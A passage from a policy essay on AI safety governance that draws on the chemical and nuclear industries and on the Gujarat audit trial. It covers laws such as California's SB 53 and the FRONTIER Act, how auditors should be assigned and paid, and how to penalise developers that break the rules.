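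The largest fine under California's SB 53 would be 0.2 per cent of the same gain. The law relies more on publicity. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, and if it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version with its reasons. A developer that left a safety body could still drop a thirty-day test that it had written into its framework, but it would have to do so openly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies, and says California still needs better ways to check what companies report. On its own, the law is a weak substitute for the body's testing rule, but it would make a departure harder to hide.

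Australia's plan is closer to a testing rule. The government announced it on 10 November 2026, along with a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers that want to operate in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, and a new regulator would enforce this. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover or how thorough an evaluation must be.

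A leading developer could respond by threatening to leave Australia. Facebook did something similar in February 2021, when it blocked news in the country over a law that would have made it pay publishers. It restored the news within days, after the government agreed to amend the law. The EU would be much harder to abandon because its market is far larger.

In the United States, developers would be more likely to ask Congress to override state laws, as it did when it cancelled the waivers for California's truck rules. They could also bargain with the administration. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations. The federal government can evidently stop a model without a testing law, but enforcement that depends on negotiation favours companies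 with good access to officials.

A backstop can also discourage members from obstructing a body from inside. Thomas proposes letting the public supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response is inadequate. If a leading developer blocked the thirty-day rule in committee, the government might then impose a forty-day rule.

### Whether incumbents gain too much

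Each of these designs can protect the companies that are already ahead. A compulsory $20 million test costs 0.1 per cent of sales for a developer that sells $20 billion a year, but 20 per cent for a start-up that sells $100 million. FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Mergers and cheaper online trading explain some of the fall, but small brokers have long complained about the cost of compliance.

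The established companies may also decide who bears the cost. 李 reports in 华尔街见闻 that people in the industry already fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models. Fortune reports that Demis Hassabis proposed putting representatives of the open-source community on the board of his standards body. That would help a little, but a few seats would not stop the largest developers from writing tests that only they could afford.

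One better remedy is for the standards body to publish its criteria, give newcomers a route to full voting rights and let outsiders use its rules. The IACS settlement shows that a powerful body can do all this without weakening its inspections. For open models, Thomas suggests a public register, with the first round of testing at public expense. Public funding could help small developers of closed models in the same way.

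Laws can exempt small firms altogether. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to entrench the leaders. But a small company with a dangerous model also faces lighter duties. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company, but would bring back the burden on start-ups. That burden seems worth accepting where a model could help someone make a biological weapon, as long as the start-up does not have to pay to have its model tested.

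A more awkward problem is that leading firms stay in a body partly because it protects them from competition. The United States implemented the Montreal Protocol partly by giving existing CFC producers free quotas based on their 1986 output. The producers could expect large windfall profits as supply shrank and prices rose, so they had less reason to fight the treaty. Congress took back part of the windfall by taxing the chemicals from 1990, a year after the treaty took effect, when the producers could no longer stop it.

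## Inspecting members and penalising breaches

If nobody notices, a member of a safety body can gain more by quietly breaking the rules than by leaving, because it keeps its vote, certificate and reputation. The body therefore needs inspectors who can find breaches and penalties that a large member cannot ignore. The American chemical industry at first had neither. In the nuclear industry, one large utility resisted for years despite inspections and penalties of this kind.

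### A chemical industry code without inspectors

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident damaged them all. In 1989 their main trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies chose their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent in a yearly report signed by the chief executive.

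The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but ten years later it had expelled nobody. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code worked anyway. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each narrow sector and year, they then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit:

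E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, which King and Lenox measured by its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are the values that best fit that sector's plants in that year. A plant that emitted more than E* was dirtier than its peers. They averaged these scores across each company's plants and tracked the changes from year to year.

Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and dirtier relative to their sector. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, but that test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that membership slowed it down.

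The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The cuts sped up after the code began, but only among non-members. Perhaps the code shifted public pressure onto companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse than they were.

Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, published in 2013, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside, but cut accidents by about two-thirds. The most likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the member's own plant, while steady pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a code without inspectors can help companies do what they already want to. In AI, such a code would probably do less about harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

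By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks, according to an industry reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Outside certification of members' management systems followed a few years later. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

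It is less clear how much certification helped. The 2013 pollution study's data end in 2001, before certification began, and the accident study does not separate the years before certification from the years after. Auditors who certify a management system also mainly check that a company has the right procedures, and a plant can have those and still pollute heavily.

### Nuclear plants and their inspectors

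American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect every nuclear plant and grade it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's president would show the latest grades, plant by plant, to a closed meeting of the utilities' chief executives. The executives had good reason to care about one another's grades, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the utilities.

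INPO also had outside help. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), could ask for INPO's inspection reports as a condition of cover. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could shut a plant down.

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, tested all of these arrangements. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the history in a letter to the utility's board. Austin, one of the executives whose management the letter criticised, had to forward it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

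INPO first warned the utility's chief executive about declining standards after an inspection in December 1984. It returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. The executives reacted so defensively to the results that INPO sent the chief executive a separate letter about their reaction. INPO then sent a team to check on progress, and Pate raised his concerns with the chief executive in private. In October 1986 the grade improved to 4.

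The improvement did not last. Late that year Philadelphia Electric put six General Electric engineers on shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about the operators' behaviour, without result, and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. The chairman of the NRC later also blamed management for failing to correct the operators. INPO had identified the weak management 27 months earlier, but its inspectors had apparently missed the sleeping.

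Philadelphia Electric kept resisting even with the plant closed. In September 1987 INPO rated it 5 again. That December the utility refused to show INPO the interviews from its own investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted. The interviews showed that the problems were more serious than the utility had told INPO. They described a control room in which everybody was asleep, operators playing video games, and rubber-band fights.

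Pate blamed the head office in his letter. He wrote that the plant manager and the operators' supervisors had lost their jobs, but that apparently nobody at headquarters had faced consequences. He asked the chief executive to send copies to NEIL, the chairman of the NRC, and the other utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom. By September the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, who is named in a letter to the NRC (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988).

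It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because a closed nuclear plant is extremely expensive and the NRC was furious. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) quotes a spokesman who called the chairman's rebuke of the executives "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give". For more than two years before the shutdown, grades and private letters had not been enough. But INPO gave the board and the regulator a detailed record in which it blamed senior management, something the utility had been trying to avoid.

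An AI safety body could bypass executives, as Pate did. Members could agree when they join that a severe finding will automatically go to their directors, insurers and largest investors. The agreement has to come first because a developer already in trouble is unlikely to agree to this.

The comparison with the nuclear industry has limits. King and Lenox point out that it had fewer companies than the chemical industry, less competition between them, and a powerful regulator in the background. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely. A developer that learned of a rival's poor grade could tell the rival's customers, so members might press for softer grades or no grades at all.

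### Who pays the auditor

INPO's members fund it jointly, so a utility that gets a 5 can't hire a more lenient inspector. Most auditors have no such protection. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must send the regulator an audit every year, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors need a licence, can lose it for false reports, and may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

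Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years, while the rest carried on as before.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, fees depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

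Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut this share by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors honestly reported that they were far above the limit.

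The trial tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, and an example shows why. Suppose an AI auditor's licence is worth $30 million to it, and a reputation for leniency would bring it $10 million in future contracts. If a false pass has a one in five chance of being caught by a repeat check, and the auditor would then lose its licence, the expected loss is $6 million, so the auditor gains by lying. If someone other than the developer assigns the contracts, leniency wins the auditor no new business, and even a small chance of losing the licence deters lying. The developer could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed $6 million to make up for the risk.

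AI tests are harder to repeat than pollution readings. Two engineers with the same equipment should measure about the same amount of sulphur dioxide, but two honest evaluators may get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its capabilities. A repeat check would need the same version of the model and the same written test, and even then the body should penalise only large or one-sided differences.

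### Who would check AI developers

Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat did. Other AI arrangements improve on this to varying degrees.

Dario Amodei's proposal to base evaluators permanently inside AI companies has a close precedent in the General Electric engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, who saw what INPO's visiting inspectors had missed. But the operators barred one of the engineers from part of the control room, and the utility's managers did not act on the engineers' complaints. The complaints had an effect only when the engineers took them to the regulator. An embedded evaluator needs the same freedom to report to someone outside the company without asking permission, and it should be guaranteed in writing. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so it can choose the evaluators and largely set their terms.

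California legislators proposed two further approaches in 2025. SB 813, in its original form, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would have some protection against lawsuits over harm its model caused. This protection gives developers a reason to join, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. A register might expose a dishonest auditor, but a developer could still hire and pay whichever registered auditor it liked.

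From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits, which Tam describes as independent checks of compliance. Such an audit tests whether a developer did what it promised, so a developer with a weak safety policy can pass easily.

The most detailed plan is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result.

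The second layer covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion over the same three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it, including for models used only internally. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough.

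Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves the technical standards to the verifiers and so can adapt as AI changes. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of the group that devised the verifier model, compares verification to an independent crash test. The comparison is a little generous, because much of the verifier's work would be judging developers' policies, monitoring and management.

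| Arrangement | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Auditors can lose their licence |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Unannounced repeat checks |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Depends on the agreement | Permanent access |
| SB 813, 2025 version | The developer, from a state-approved list | Presumably the developer | The state can withdraw approval |
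| AB 1405, 2025 version | The developer | The developer | A public register and a way to complain |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | A compulsory audit every year |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer | The fee cannot depend on the result |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer, from a licensed list | In practice, the developer | The government gets the report at the same time |

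None of the AI arrangements has the random assignment or the central fund that Gujarat tested. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Gujarat's repeat checks, since the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. But it would not have to, and an official under pressure from a leading developer might prefer not to. Requiring repeat checks on a fixed, randomly chosen share of assessments, such as Gujarat's 20 per cent, would remove that discretion.

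Licensing helps less than it seems, given that Gujarat's auditors also had licences to lose. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be unsafe, but the harm might already have happened. It would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it was guilty of wilful misconduct. This immunity may persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it removes one reason to be careful. The verification clause does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, though the department's conflict-of-interest rules might.

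Congress could fix most of this by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers at random and pay them from fees on developers. Developers would object, with some justification, that a new verifier needs months to understand their systems. Verifiers could therefore serve fixed terms of perhaps three years, and a developer could reject one candidate who has a real conflict of interest. If only two or three organisations are competent to do the work, random assignment will achieve less, because each will keep inspecting the same developers.

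A private body such as SAFA could do the same without waiting for a law. It should hire the auditors itself, using members' fees. If members instead agreed on what each would pay its own auditor, they would come close to price-fixing.

### Disciplining the largest member

Honest inspection achieves little if the largest member can block the penalty. Suppose the five developers in the earlier example vote in proportion to their sales, and a penalty needs two-thirds of the votes. The developer with 40 per cent can block any penalty against itself. If it cannot vote on its own case, three of the four smaller members can impose a penalty, which then needs 40 of the remaining 60 votes.

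Barring accused members from voting on their own cases may not be enough to get rules enforced, as the EU found in 2003. France and Germany had both broken its limit on budget deficits. Each could vote on the other's case but not its own, and proposals to take tougher steps against them failed to get a two-thirds majority.

In 2011 the EU reversed its voting rule on fines for countries that use the euro, so that a fine that the European Commission recommends now stands unless a large majority of governments votes it down within ten days. A safety body with five members could adopt the same rule, and an accused developer would then need three of the other four to vote against its penalty. But the rule only works if somebody proposes a penalty. In 2016 the Commission recommended no fine for Spain and Portugal, although both had missed their deficit targets.

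It would be better for an independent panel, not the members, to decide individual cases. Competition law is another reason for this, since rivals who vote to punish a competitor look a lot like a cartel. The accused member could still try to change the rule it is accused of breaking, or threaten to withhold its share of the budget. Rule changes should therefore not apply to cases already under way, and members should pay their fees a year in advance.

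A developer could also avoid a penalty by resigning. If it skips a test on 1 March and the body opens a case on 10 March, it could resign the next day. A six-month notice period would keep it under the rules until September. The body should also be able to finish a case after a member leaves, as FINRA can for two years after a broker resigns.

A notice period also gives the other members time to respond. In the leaving inequality, the small firm left because it put the chance that its rivals would follow at only 0.1. If notice raised that chance to 0.3, the firm would expect to gain $380 million by leaving and lose $400 million, so it would narrowly stay. However, one resignation could start a rush, with every member giving notice in the same week. A very long notice period would also start to look like a penalty for leaving, which European law discourages.

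The fine needed to deter a breach depends on how often breaches are caught. Suppose a member gains $50 million by releasing a later model than the one it tested. If the standards body catches one such breach in four, the fine has to exceed $200 million to make cheating unprofitable. The body could catch more breaches by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested model and comparing it with the released one. If this check caught nine breaches in ten, a fine of about $56 million would be enough.

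A member will also resign rather than pay a fine that costs it more than leaving would. With the original figures, the leading developer is $440 million better off inside the body than outside, so it would pay a $200 million fine but resign over one of $500 million. Members could put down a deposit when they join, which the body would keep if they resigned without paying a fine.

Expulsion is a poor threat against a leading developer. In the earlier example, the thirty-day rule ends if the largest member leaves, so expelling that member would end it for everyone, and the member knows this. Smaller penalties are more believable because the body can impose them without ending the rule.

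Elinor Ostrom found in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation successfully for generations usually punished a first offence lightly and repeat offences more heavily. An AI body could start by giving the member a private finding and a deadline, then reinspect early at the member's expense, as INPO did. If the breach continued, it could inform the member's directors and insurers, impose a fine, and suspend the member's vote. After that, it could withdraw the certificate of the model concerned, while keeping the developer bound by the rules for its other models.

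Daily fines are useful against a member that stalls, provided the fines are large enough. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that refused to let its verifier in for thirty days could owe $30 million, far less than the $500 million that the developer in the leaving inequality gained while its rivals kept testing.

Some breaches are too dangerous for a gradual approach. Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A private body has no power to suspend a model, so its rules should let it skip the earlier steps and go straight to a regulator.
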